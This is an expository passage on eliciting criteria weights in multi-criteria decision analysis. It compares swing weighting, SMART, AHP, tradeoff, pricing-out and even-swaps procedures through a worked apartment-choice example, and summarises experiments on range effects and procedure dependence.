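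Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, tested range effects with real work and pay. Their 1,603 participants each ranked four short work contracts, knowing they might have to carry one out. Everyone saw the same two fixed contracts, which paid £2.20 for nine counting tasks and £2.70 for twelve. The other two widened either the range of pay, to between 10p and £4.80, or the range of work, to between one and 20 tasks. These extra contracts should not have affected which of the two fixed ones a person preferred.

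The ranges made no difference when pay and counting tasks were the only criteria. About 48 per cent of people preferred the easier contract when the range of work was wide, and 47 per cent did when the range of pay was wide. The researchers then added two other kinds of task to every contract. With these four criteria, 43.4 per cent preferred the easier contract when the range of work was wide, but only 30.5 per cent did when the range of pay was wide. People apparently focused more on money when the range of pay was wide. A bonus for answering within 30 seconds produced a similar effect of 9.5 percentage points, even with two criteria.

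The direction of the effect is not settled. An earlier experiment with a similar two-criterion design found a shift of about 10 points the other way, as if a wide range made each difference look smaller. Bondi and colleagues suggest that this happens in simple choices, while wide ranges attract attention in complicated ones. However, their own simple version showed no effect in either direction.

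Most apartment searches involve at least four criteria, so one €3,000 penthouse in the results might make a user more concerned about rent. This is only a possibility, because the contract experiment measured rankings rather than stated weights. Still, a system can easily remove apartments the user would never take before asking about tradeoffs, and give the user time to answer.

### Fixing the scales in advance

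Monat interprets the evidence on weights differently. He argues that if people have stable ideas about what matters and resist changing them, analysts should stop asking them to. He blames local scales, which run from the worst to the best option on the current list. He would instead use global scales, which run from what the person considers terrible to what they consider excellent, based on experience or imagination. Ordinary importance ratings could then serve as weights, whatever options were available.

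His main example is a buyer choosing between three cars. Price has a weight of 0.7, and the other three criteria have 0.1 each.

| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance (0–10) | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style (0–10) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Score on local scales, weights unadjusted | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |

The Cavalier is worse than the Accord on everything except price, but it wins by a wide margin because it is $200 cheaper. (Monat's text prints the Accord's score as 0.3, but his table of values gives 3.0.) The Cavalier would still win, by 5.07 to 4.94, if a buyer adjusted the weights with an index of 0.62.

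Monat then supposes that the buyer considers $12,000 an excellent price and $20,000 a terrible one. On that scale all three prices score close to 5 out of 10, and the Accord wins. His calculation leaves performance and style on local scales and changes the weights slightly, but the Accord also wins with all four criteria on global scales and the original weights, scoring 5.5 to the Saturn's 5.0 and the Cavalier's 4.9.

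A global scale needs matching weights as much as a local one does. The Accord should win only if the buyer's 0.7 refers to the difference between $20,000 and $12,000. Suppose the apartment hunter considers €600 an excellent rent and €1,800 a terrible one, with the other two scales as before. The rent range is now €1,200, twice the original, so the weight of rent should double before rescaling. If the user keeps the weights at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, C scores 0.625 and B only 0.58. These weights imply that a minute is worth €24, double what the user would pay, and the resulting recommendation costs them €96 a month, which is a worse mistake than the one the short scale caused.

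Monat answers that people already have such ranges in mind, perhaps subconsciously, when they say that one thing matters more than another. He acknowledges that nobody has yet verified this. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested much the same in 1978, but saw that it did not settle how to scale the value functions to fit the weights. The closest thing to a test counts against Monat's view, since von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than weights for stated ranges. Monat objects that they never asked people for their global extremes.

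Monat's own experiments don't resolve the question. In the first, 42 students and staff at his university weighted the criteria for a similar trio of cars, this time priced around $23,000. The Saturn ranked above the Cavalier for all of them when he combined importance ratings with global scales, but the Cavalier ranked higher for six of them when he combined swing weights with local scales. He treats those six results as errors, but the Saturn costs $100 more and is better by only one mile per gallon and one point of style, so a thrifty buyer could sensibly choose the Cavalier.

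The global scales also made the Saturn almost certain to win. The typical participant's price scale ran from $18,000 to $31,000, so $100 counted for less than a tenth of a point out of ten. If fuel economy and style had equal weights, price would have needed about 20 times the weight of either for the Cavalier to win. Because nearly any weights would pass this test, it can't show whether people's weights fit their scales. The scales also varied widely between participants, and the price they considered terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000.

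The experiment does show that swing weighting is harder for people. Two-thirds of the participants preferred rating importance, and some found swing weighting confusing. Monat also found that the median swing weight for the same $200 price difference was 0.11 in cases where the two methods agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed. Some people had apparently weighted price in general rather than that difference, despite the instructions.

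A fixed scale also keeps the user's weights correct when the listings change, because the user gave those weights for the stated ranges. When C disappears, the assistant can leave the rent scale at €900 to €1,500, and B still leads A by 0.58 to 0.55. The next listing can even fall outside the scale. A rent of €1,560 would score −0.1, which the additive model can handle if the value function is still a straight line there. The range should be wide enough to cover the apartments the user is likely to see, but narrow enough for them to picture both ends.

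### Wording the question

The question "How important is price?" doesn't give a price range, so the user has to assume one. Suppose the user replies that rent matters twice as much as the commute, and the commute scale runs from 55 minutes to 15. If they were thinking of monthly rents from €900 to €1,500, each minute cut from the commute is worth €7.50 a month to them. If they were thinking of €900 to €1,200, it is worth €3.75. The assistant can't tell which range they meant, and the user may not know either.

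Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that the word "importance" was part of the problem, because it suggests something fixed across situations. They proposed dropping it and asking how much more a person would like improving one criterion from worst to best than improving another. For the apartment, an assistant could ask, "Which would you rather have, rent of €900 instead of €1,500, or a commute of 15 minutes instead of 55?" It can then ask how much better the preferred change is.

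The user in this example values the 40 minutes at €480 a month, so they would take the €600 saving. If the question offered €900 instead of €1,200, they would take the shorter commute. Rent matters more to them when the difference in rent is above €480, and the commute matters more when it is below, so an assistant that records either one as the top priority will be wrong in the other case.

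## Procedures for obtaining weights

Once an assistant has stated the ranges, it can ask about the swings in several ways, which do not all produce the same recommendation. To compare them, suppose that the user from the apartment example answers every question as accurately as its form allows. The correct weights for rent, commute and size are still 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the correct choice is B, which scores 0.58 against 0.55 for A and 0.50 for C. Few people answer so precisely, so it also matters how inaccurate an answer can be before the choice changes.

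### Direct rating and SMART

The simplest procedure, direct rating, is to ask for the weights themselves. The assistant describes the three improvements and asks the user to divide 100 points among them according to how much each is worth. The user gives rent 50, the commute 40 and size 10, and dividing by 100 turns these points into weights. Some versions have no fixed total. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, for instance, let people give any numbers they liked. The assistant then has to divide each number by the sum of them all. Rezaei and colleagues write this step as

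wⱼ = sⱼ / Σ sⱼ

where sⱼ is the score for criterion j. SMART and swing weighting end with the same step.

Direct rating is quick, but the user has to judge every criterion at once. With a fixed total, five more points for rent must come from another criterion. If they come from the commute, the weights become 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, and A beats B by 0.60 to 0.57. Fischer found that people who rate importance directly tend to ignore the ranges, so the question also has to name the swings.

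Wall and MacKenzie (2015), in *Multiple Objective Decision Making*, consider direct rating feasible for at most three or four criteria. For longer lists, they group the criteria under headings, ask for weights within each group, and multiply each of these by the group's weight. If the "journey" group has a weight of 0.4 and the user splits it five to three between travel time and number of changes, travel time gets 0.25 and number of changes gets 0.15.

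Headings also make the common answer "everything matters equally" ambiguous. Suppose the list consists of rent, travel time, changes and size, with travel time and changes grouped under "journey". If the four items have equal weights, the journey gets 0.5 in total, twice as much as rent. If the three headings have equal weights, it gets a third, the same as rent. Wall and MacKenzie recommend putting such implications to the person directly. Here the assistant could ask whether the whole journey matters twice as much to the user as the rent.

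SMART, the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique, replaces the division of points with a series of comparisons. Edwards (1976), in *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making*, wanted a method that a busy official could learn easily. The person ranks the criteria and gives the least important one 10 points. Starting at 10 rather than 1 leaves room for fine distinctions in whole numbers. They then work up the ranking, scoring each criterion by how many times more important it is than the least important one.

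In the apartment example, the assistant asks which improvement is worth least to the user. The user picks size, which gets 10 points. The commute improvement is worth four times as much, so it gets 40, and the rent improvement gets 50. The total is 100, so the weights are again 0.5 for rent, 0.4 for commute and 0.1 for size, and B wins.

Edwards also has people compare each new score with all the earlier ones. This helps because people find it hard to say exactly how many times better a large improvement is than a small one. Suppose the user first gives rent 60 points. The weights would be 0.55, 0.36 and 0.09, and A would win by 0.59 to 0.57. But a score of 60 makes the rent improvement worth one and a half times the commute improvement. When the assistant points this out, the user sees that this ratio is too high and lowers the score to 50. Edwards expected people to make such revisions.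 He thought SMART was better than direct rating on a scale from 0 to 100, but doubted that the difference mattered much in practice.

He also advised against long lists, calling eight criteria plenty and 15 too many. When a few important criteria take a large share of the 100 points, the minor ones can have meaningful weights only if there are few of them.

The original SMART question was about the "importance" of each criterion. Edwards knew that the scores had to fit the scales and warned that people usually need careful instruction to understand this. According to Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, *SMARTS and SMARTER* (Edwards and Barron, 1994) later listed the original procedure's shortcomings and stressed that importance should clearly refer to the ranges.

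### Swing weighting

Swing weighting starts from the worst case. The assistant asks the user to imagine the worst apartment the ranges allow, which costs €1,500 a month, has a 55-minute commute and measures 40 m². It then asks which attribute the user would improve first if they could move it all the way to its best level. The user chooses rent, and that improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The user chooses the commute next, and the assistant asks how good that swing would be compared with the first. The user gives it 80 points, and then gives size 20. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for rent, 0.4 for commute and 0.1 for size. With these weights, B scores highest.

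Wall and MacKenzie use a military radar to illustrate what the scores mean. The person first pictures a useless radar, with a range of 0 km, no communication links and no protection against jamming. This radar has a value of 0, and one that has a range of 1,000 km but is otherwise the same has a value of 100. On that scale, the person gives the useless radar 67 if only the links are changed, to five, and 33 if only the protection is added. The weights are therefore 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

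The apartment scores likewise describe whole apartments. The score of 80 belongs to one that costs €1,500 and has 40 m² but is only 15 minutes away. It means that, for the user, shortening the worst apartment's commute to 15 minutes would improve it four-fifths as much as lowering its price to €900. A user who gives an 80 because a short commute is "very good" is grading the commute by itself instead of comparing these two improvements.

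The assistant can use the same numbers to test the user's understanding. Since 80 and 20 add up to 100, an apartment with the best commute, the largest size and the highest rent should be exactly as good to the user as one with the lowest rent and the worst of everything else. If that seems absurd to the user, at least one of the scores is wrong.

A small difference in the commute score can change the choice of apartment. If size stays at 20 points, B ranks first when the commute gets more than 72. A user who says 80 gets B, and one who rounds down to 70 gets A. The mistake costs only €36 a month, but it shows that an assistant should not rely much on the last digit of a score.

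Wall and MacKenzie note that swing weights contain three kinds of information: the order of the criteria, their relative importance and the width of their ranges. Some procedures require less information.

### Weights from a ranking

An assistant can stop after the first step of swing weighting, which is ranking the swings. It asks the user to rank the three improvements, then uses a formula to convert the ranking into weights. Roszkowska (2013), in *Rank Ordering Criteria Weighting Methods*, argues that people are usually more confident about the order of their criteria than about exact weights. She also considers ranking useful when time is short or the person knows little about the subject.

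The best-known formula gives rank-order-centroid weights. With n criteria, the one in place r gets

w₍ᵣ₎ = (1/n) × (1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/n)

For three criteria, this gives

- first place: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.61
- second place: (1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.28
- third place: (1/3)/3 = 0.11

The user ranks rent first, the commute second and size third. A then scores 0.67, B 0.55 and C 0.39, so the assistant recommends A. Under these weights, a minute off the commute is worth about €7 a month, but the user would pay €12.

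The formula comes from averaging all the weights that fit the ranking. With two criteria, the higher weight must lie between 0.5 and 1. If every value in that interval is equally likely, the average is 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for the other criterion. With three criteria, the possible weights form a triangle. At one corner the first criterion has all the weight, at another the first two have half each, and at the last each has a third. The triangle's centroid is the average of its corners, so the first weight is the average of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, as in the formula.

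In the apartment example, the best apartment differs at each corner of the triangle: A if only rent counts, B if rent and the commute count equally and size not at all, and C if all three count equally. The ranking alone therefore rules out none of them. If every point in the triangle is equally likely, A is best in 74 per cent of cases, B in 16 per cent and C in 10 per cent, so A is a reasonable bet for an assistant that knows only the ranking. For this user, however, B is best because the commute matters almost as much as rent, which the ranking does not show.

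Among other formulas, the rank-sum method gives three criteria 3, 2 and 1 points, and the rank-reciprocal method gives them 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Dividing each number by its method's total gives the weights. The equal-ratio method makes each weight a fixed fraction of the one above it. Apartment A scores highest under all of these methods, but the scores of the other two apartments vary.

| Formula | Weights (rent, commute, size) | A | B | C |
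|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Rank sum | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Equal ratio (0.716) | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The evidence is mixed on which formula is best. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* compared three formulas and found rank-order-centroid weights the most accurate at identifying the best option, though all three did surprisingly well. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* tested eight formulas against a large sample of weights that people had given. Sum reciprocal came closest to those weights on average. The equal-ratio method, with the ratio of 0.716 used in the table, did just as well on three of the four measures, and rank sum was generally next.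 Rank-order-centroid weights did relatively poorly, despite their good record in simulations.

One possible reason is that real weights are more even than those the centroid formula produces. For three criteria, the equal-ratio and rank-sum methods both give the top criterion less weight than the centroid formula does. But people also tend to spread their weights too evenly when they answer, so a formula that matches their answers well may reproduce part of that error.

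### The analytic hierarchy process

In the analytic hierarchy process, the user compares the criteria two at a time. Saaty (1990), who invented the method, explains it in *How to make a decision* using stones of known weight. For each pair, he divides the weight of the heavier stone by that of the lighter one, and the table of these ratios gives the relative weight of every stone. Nobody knows the weights of criteria in advance, so people estimate each ratio with a whole number from 1 to 9 or a matching phrase. A 1 means equal importance, 3 moderately more, 5 strongly more, 7 very strongly more and 9 extremely more, with the even numbers for judgments in between.

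In Saaty's full process, people compare the options in the same way under each criterion. To keep the example comparable, suppose the assistant scores the apartments as before and uses Saaty's process only for the weights. The assistant also names the swings in each question, because the usual wording asks only which criterion is more important and by how much.

The user judges the rent swing to be worth five times the size swing, and the commute swing four times the size swing. Both answers are exactly right. The rent swing is therefore worth 1.25 times the commute swing, but the scale has nothing between 1 and 2. The user answers 2 for this pair, because they prefer the rent swing and 1 would mean that the two are equal. The assistant enters the answers in a table, with the reverse comparisons as fractions.

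| | Rent | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Commute | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| Size | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1 |

If the answers agreed perfectly, every column would contain the same weights in different units. Here they disagree, because two of the answers imply that rent matters 8 times as much as size (2 times 4), and the user said 5. Saaty's solution is the principal eigenvector, the set of weights that stays in the same proportions when multiplied by the table. With three criteria, the assistant can get the same result by multiplying the numbers in each row and taking the cube root, which gives 2.15 for rent, 1.26 for the commute and 0.37 for size. Dividing by their sum, 3.78, gives weights of 0.57, 0.33 and 0.10. With these weights, A scores higher than B, 0.62 to 0.56.

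The two comparisons with size were enough to find the right weights and recommend B, because the entries in the size column (5, 4 and 1) are proportional to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The error came from the additional comparison between rent and the commute, which changed the recommendation to A. If the user had answered 1 instead of 2 in that comparison, the weights would have been 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10, and the system would have recommended B.

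The phrases can make this worse. A user who thinks the rent improvement is somewhat better than the commute improvement might well call it "moderately more important", which counts as 3. The weight of rent then rises to 0.63 and A's lead grows to 0.12, which makes a close decision look easy.

Saaty defends the whole numbers in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1999), arguing that small errors in the judgments have little effect on the eigenvector. For items closer than 2 to 1, he suggests comparing the differences between them as if they were separate items. This requires several close items, because if only rent and the commute are close, there is a single difference and nothing to compare it with.

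The balanced scale that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen tested is a better remedy for this user. It keeps the nine steps but changes their values to 1, 1.22, 1.5, 1.86, 2.33, 3, 4, 5.67 and 9. The steps nearest to the user's true ratios are 1.22, 5.67 and 4. They give weights of 0.51, 0.40 and 0.09, and B scores higher, 0.58 to 0.56.

Comparing every pair of n criteria takes n(n − 1)/2 answers, which is three for three criteria, ten for five, and 28 for eight. The assistant can then measure how well the answers agree with one another, which it could not do with only the minimum number needed to set the weights.

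### The tradeoff procedure

In the tradeoff procedure, the user says when two apartments are equally good, and the assistant calculates the weights from those answers. Unlike in the procedures above, the user doesn't have to say how many times better one improvement is than another.

Sun and colleagues set out the steps. The user first compares hypothetical apartments that each have one criterion at its best level and the others at their worst. This user prefers the one with the lowest rent, so rent becomes the reference criterion. The assistant then describes two more apartments, both with 40 m²:

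- The first costs €1,500 and is 15 minutes away.
- The second is 55 minutes away, and its rent is open.

The assistant asks what rent would make the second apartment just as good as the first. The user answers €1,020. The commute swing is therefore worth as much as a rent cut from €1,500 to €1,020. In a second question, one apartment costs €1,500 and has 70 m², while the other has 40 m² and an unspecified rent. Both are 55 minutes away. The user answers €1,380.

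With a linear value function, a rent of €1,020 has a value of (1,500 − 1,020)/600, or 0.8, and €1,380 has a value of 0.2. Equally good apartments have equal scores, and everything at its worst level adds zero, so

w(commute) = 0.8 × w(rent)
w(size) = 0.2 × w(rent)
w(rent) + w(commute) + w(size) = 1

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives 2 × w(rent) = 1. The weights are therefore 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and B scores highest. The answers also show that the user values 40 minutes at €480 a month, or €12 a minute, and 30 m² at €120, or €4 per square metre.

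The assistant has to choose the right criterion for the user to fill in. Suppose it fixed the rent cut at €600 and asked how short the commute would have to be to match it. A user who values each minute saved at €12 would need to save 50 minutes, and the resulting five-minute commute is outside the range. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen explain that the analyst needs the ranking first to avoid such questions.

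An assistant can also break the question into easier ones. If the second apartment's rent is €1,200, the user prefers the first, because saving €300 does not make up for 40 minutes. The user prefers the second apartment if its rent is €900, the first if the second's rent is €1,050, and the second if its rent is €1,000. The balancing rent is therefore between €1,000 and €1,050. With size valued as before, B wins for any balancing rent in that interval, so the user need not name an exact figure.

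Unlike the scoring methods, the tradeoff procedure requires the value function for rent before the assistant can calculate any weights. If the first cuts in rent are worth more to the user than later ones, €1,020 might have a value of 0.93 and €1,380 a value of 0.33. The same two answers would then give weights of 0.44, 0.41 and 0.15. With swing weighting, the shape of the value functions does not affect the weights calculated from the scores of 100, 80 and 20.

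The shape still affects the apartments' scores, whatever the weights. If a rent of €1,200 had a value of 0.4 instead of 0.5, B would score 0.53 with the user's original weights, and A would win. Edwards accepted straight lines wherever more of something is always better or always worse. He reported that the resulting scores typically correlate above 0.99 with those from curved functions. But even when the scores correlate that highly across many options, straight and curved functions can rank two options as close as A and B differently.

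Edwards had a more basic objection to the tradeoff procedure. In his experience, judgments of indifference between hypothetical options are "unreliable and unrepresentative of real preferences". He thought such judgments bored inexperienced people, who then rejected the exercise or accepted whatever answer the sequence of questions suggested. This was a practitioner's impression from public planning, where the options can be very abstract. Apartment hunters already compare rents and journey times, so they may find the questions more natural.

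The procedure also suits some criteria better than others. When Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen had people weigh up jobs, their tradeoff questions treated criteria such as job security as if they varied continuously, and they warned that this might be asking too much. For apartments, rent can usually serve as the criterion that varies. The assistant can then ask what rent would make up for having no balcony, even though an apartment either has a balcony or doesn't.

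### Pricing out

When one of the criteria is money, the assistant can ask the user to put prices on the others, a method analysts call pricing out. For example, it asks how much more rent the user would pay each month for a 15-minute commute instead of a 55-minute one, and for 70 m² instead of 40 m². The user answers €480 for the shorter commute and €120 for the extra space.

The assistant can then convert differences in commute and size into rent. It takes each apartment's rent and subtracts what the user would pay to have that apartment's commute and size instead of a 55-minute commute and 40 m².

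| Apartment | Rent | Value of commute | Value of size | Adjusted rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €900 | €0 | €60 | €840 |
| B | €1,200 | €360 | €36 | €804 |
| C | €1,500 | €480 | €120 | €900 |

B ranks first because its adjusted rent is the lowest, €36 below A's and €96 below C's, the same margins as before. If the assistant needs weights, it can divide each swing's price (€600, €480 and €120) by the total of €1,200.

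The questions and answers closely resemble those of the tradeoff procedure, since €1,500 minus €480 is €1,020. But fixed prices work only if the value function for rent is a straight line, while the tradeoff equations can also handle a curved one.

Users can easily check the result because it is in euros, but they may find it harder to price things that nobody sells separately. Wall and MacKenzie make this point about national defence, where no market sets a price for a unit of deterrence. A tenant has similar difficulty pricing the feeling of safety on the walk home and might refuse to name a figure. A score out of 100 may then be easier to give.

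### Even swaps

*Even Swaps* (Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, 2020) describes a method that needs no weights. An even swap, in the definition used for *Smart Choices*, makes two options equal on one criterion and compensates for the change on another. Once every option has the same level on a criterion, that criterion can be dropped because it no longer affects the decision.

Suppose the assistant starts by setting all three commutes to B's 25 minutes. It asks the user how much more rent they would accept for A if the commute took 25 minutes instead of 55. The user says €360, so the assistant replaces A with an equally good apartment that costs €1,260 and is 25 minutes away. C's commute would get ten minutes longer, and the user wants €120 off the rent in return. The assistant then sets the sizes to B's 49 m² in the same way. A loses 6 m², which the user values at €24, and C loses 21 m², which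 they value at €84.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | €900, 55 min, 55 m² | €1,200, 25 min, 49 m² | €1,500, 15 min, 70 m² |
| All commutes 25 min | €1,260, 55 m² | €1,200, 49 m² | €1,380, 70 m² |
| All sizes 49 m² | €1,236 | €1,200 | €1,296 |

Only the rent still differs, and B is the cheapest. The user has chosen it without giving a weight, and the assistant hasn't needed a value function. Each swap concerns a change to a particular apartment at its actual rent, so the user can ask for different compensation at different points in the range. Someone might accept €360 more in rent for 30 minutes off a long journey but only €60 more for 10 minutes off a short one.

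The disadvantage is that the number of questions grows with the number of options. With m options and n criteria, the user may have to make (m − 1)(n − 1) swaps. That is four here, but 36 for ten apartments and five criteria. Each new apartment can require another n − 1 swaps, whereas an assistant that has the user's weights can score it immediately.

The assistant can reduce the work by dropping an option as soon as another dominates it on the remaining criteria. Mustajoki and Hämäläinen (2005), in *A Preference Programming Approach to Make the Even Swaps Method Even Easier*, describe software that also helps find options that are "practically dominated", using an incomplete model of the user's preferences that it builds during the process.

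Suppose earlier answers had shown that the user would never pay more than €8 a month for an extra square metre. After the commute swaps, A costs €60 more than B for an extra 6 m², or €10 per square metre, and C costs €180 more than B for an extra 21 m², or nearly €9 per square metre. The software could eliminate both A and C, and the user would not have to make the last two swaps.

### Comparing the procedures

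All but two of the eight procedures lead to B. This user values the rent swing slightly more than the commute swing, and the two that fail use a ranking or a whole-number ratio, neither of which can show that the difference is slight. The other six allow a precise answer, though people may or may not be able to give one.

Even swaps are most useful for a single decision among a few options, especially when the user distrusts scores.

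The table compares the demands on the user and the assistant for n criteria and m options. The last column is a judgment based on how many figures the user must keep in mind, not a result from trials.

| Procedure | Answers needed | Form of answer | Need for value functions | Typed or spoken exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | n scores | Points, such as 50, 40 and 10 | To score the options | Either, for up to about four criteria |
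| SMART | A ranking and n − 1 scores | Multiples of the smallest swing, which gets 10 | To score the options | Better typed, so that the user can see earlier scores |
| Swing weighting | A ranking and n − 1 scores | Scores out of 100 | To score the options | Either, if the assistant repeats the two ends of each range |
| Rank-order-centroid weights | One ranking | An order | To score the options | Either; the easiest to answer aloud |
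| Analytic hierarchy process | n(n − 1)/2 ratios | A number from 1 to 9 or a phrase | To score the options, unless the user also compares them in pairs | Phrases suit speech, but only for short lists |
| Tradeoff procedure | The most valuable swing and n − 1 matches | A level, such as a rent of €1,020 | To calculate the weights and score the options | Typed, with both apartments in view; spoken as a series of choices |
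| Pricing out | n − 1 prices, if money is a criterion | An amount of money | Straight lines, if prices per unit are constant | Either |
| Even swaps | Up to (m − 1)(n − 1) swaps | A compensating change, such as €360 more rent | None | Typed, with the table in view |

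## How the procedure changes the weights

The user in the apartment example answered every question as accurately as its form allowed, and most of the procedures led to B. Real people often give different weights when asked by different methods, which researchers call procedure dependence. An assistant usually asks by only one method, so it can't tell whether another would have produced different weights. Several experiments in which the same people used more than one method show how much their weights differed and how often the differences changed which option won.

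### Several methods, the same people

In *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*, Schoemaker and Waid (1982) had 70 people judge hypothetical college applicants on verbal and quantitative test scores, school grades and extracurricular activity. They obtained each person's weights by the tradeoff procedure, by Saaty's pairwise comparisons and by asking the person to divide 100 points. They also had people rate whole applicants, and used regression to find the weights that best reproduced those ratings. For comparison, they added equal weights, which required no questions.

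The methods produced systematically different weights. According to Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, the weights were most even when people divided points and least even with Saaty's method. Schoemaker and Waid then had each participant compare 20 pairs of applicants, to test how well each set of weights predicted the answers. The four methods that used people's judgments predicted about equally well on average and clearly better than equal weights, so asking people was worthwhile, but the test did not show which method was best.

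Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested four methods on 200 people, who weighted criteria for choosing a nuclear waste site in the United States. The methods were swing weighting, the tradeoff procedure, pricing out and a ratio method, in which people say how many times more important one criterion is than another. The researchers checked whether each person's answers agreed within and across methods, and whether they matched weights from managers at the Department of Energy.

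No method passed every test. The ratio and swing weights were consistent and agreed fairly well with each other, but they differed enough from the managers' weights that the researchers doubted their usefulness. Pricing out produced the weights closest to the managers' and furthest from those of the other three methods. The tradeoff procedure produced the most contradictory answers. However, the comparison with the managers is hard to interpret, because the participants may have had different priorities for a waste site than the managers did.

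Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen ran a larger experiment over the internet. Their 407 participants, mostly students, each named three jobs they might take and chose two to five criteria for comparing them. Each person then weighted the criteria using direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, the tradeoff procedure and one version of the analytic hierarchy process, in random order.

The same job ranked first under all the methods for 69 per cent of participants, and the full ranking was the same for 56 per cent. Any two methods gave the same top job for 75 to 89 per cent of participants, depending on the pair. Rank-order-centroid weights did almost as well, giving the same top job as direct rating, SMART, swing weighting or the tradeoff procedure for 76 to 78 per cent.

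For nearly a third of participants, the recommendation depended on the method, even with only three jobs to choose from. They probably would not have noticed, because when the researchers displayed the jobs' scores without saying which method had produced them, participants thought all the methods reflected their opinions about equally well. A user's approval of a recommendation is therefore weak evidence that the weights behind it are right.

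The weights differed more than the recommendations did. The table gives the average ratios between criteria, combining groups that used the same scale.

| Method | Top criterion relative to the second | Top criterion relative to the lowest, with three criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Swing weighting | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Tradeoff procedure | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| SMART | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Analytic hierarchy process, balanced scale | 2.3 | 3.6 |
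| Analytic hierarchy process, 1 to 9 scale | 3.8 | 6.1 |

On Saaty's 1 to 9 scale, people made their top criterion almost four times as important as their second. With the other methods, the same people made it only about one and a half times as important. The results differ partly because Saaty's scale has no step between 1 and 2.

In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, half of the people who used the analytic hierarchy process saw the range of each criterion in the questions, and half did not. Showing the ranges made no difference to the weights. All the participants had already seen the ranges while using other methods or ranking the criteria, so Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen say they cannot tell whether people kept the ranges in mind throughout or disregarded them throughout. The result does not contradict the experiments that changed the ranges, because the ranges stayed the same in this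 one.

### A limited set of numbers

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen think the weights differ mainly because people choose from a few convenient numbers. In swing weighting, 62 per cent of participants used only multiples of ten, compared with 44 per cent in SMART. Few people gave scores below 10 or above 100 with either method, although SMART has no upper limit and swing scores can go down to zero.

Such numbers may reflect little more than a ranking of the criteria. Someone with two criteria might give them 100 and 80, and someone with three might give 100, 80 and 50. The ratio between the highest and lowest weights then grows from 1.25 to 2 just because there is one more criterion. In the experiment, the average ratio did increase with the number of criteria under every method.

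If the apartment hunter gave rent, the commute and size scores of 100, 80 and 50, C would win with 0.57, and A and B would tie at 0.54. The right score for size is 20, which implies that the user would pay €4 a month for an extra square metre. A score of 50 implies €10, which they may not have meant.

The verbal phrases in the analytic hierarchy process cause a similar problem. Saaty's scale converts "strongly more important" into 5, while the balanced scale converts it into 2.33. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen report that people used each phrase equally often on both scales, as if they ignored the numbers, but their figures suggest that people paid some attention to the numbers. Participants chose one of the top four steps in 30 per cent of comparisons on Saaty's scale and in 45 per cent on the balanced scale. Expressing the same ratio takes a higher step on the balanced scale, where a ratio of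 3 is the sixth step rather than the third. Participants therefore adjusted in the right direction, but too little to keep the ratios the same.

Rezaei and colleagues cite an example from Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's research in which a person scored three criteria 100, 90 and 70 with swing weighting, but 40, 20 and 10 with SMART. Suppose an apartment hunter gave those scores to rent, commute and size.

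| | Scores | Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 100, 90, 70 | 0.38, 0.35, 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| SMART | 40, 20, 10 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

The order of the criteria is the same both times, but the recommendation is C with swing weighting and A with SMART. An extra 30 square metres is worth €420 a month to this person according to the swing scores, but €150 according to the SMART scores.

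The disagreement disappears if one option is better by a large enough margin. If B cost €1,050 instead of €1,200, it would rank first under both sets of scores. This helps explain why Schoemaker and Waid found different weights but similar predictions, and why most of the job hunters got the same recommendation every time. An assistant's method of eliciting weights matters mainly when the leading options are close.

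### Where the scoring starts

That person started at 100 with swing weighting and at 10 with SMART. The scores may have differed so much because of anchoring, the tendency to start from an available number and adjust it too little.

Rezaei and colleagues compared SMART and swing weighting with 146 university students in Tehran. The students weighted cost, time, environmental friendliness and comfort for a journey by rapid bus, ordinary bus, taxi or metro. The researchers analysed the 108 students who named the same most and least important criteria under both methods. With SMART, the top criterion received an average weight of 0.42, about six times the lowest criterion's 0.07. With swing weighting, the averages were 0.36 and 0.13, a ratio of less than three.

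Insufficient adjustment could produce this pattern. For example, the apartment hunter might move each score only two-thirds of the way from the starting number to the right one.

| | Right scores (rent, commute, size) | Scores given | Rent relative to size | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, starting at 10 | 50, 40, 10 | 37, 30, 10 | 3.7 | B |
| Swing weighting, starting at 100 | 100, 80, 20 | 100, 87, 47 | 2.1 | C |

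The correct ratio of rent to size is 5, and both methods make the weights too even. Swing weighting distorts the ratio more because its error is in the lower score. It raises size from 20 to 47, which more than doubles size's weight relative to rent, while the other method lowers rent from 50 to 37, which reduces the ratio by about a quarter.

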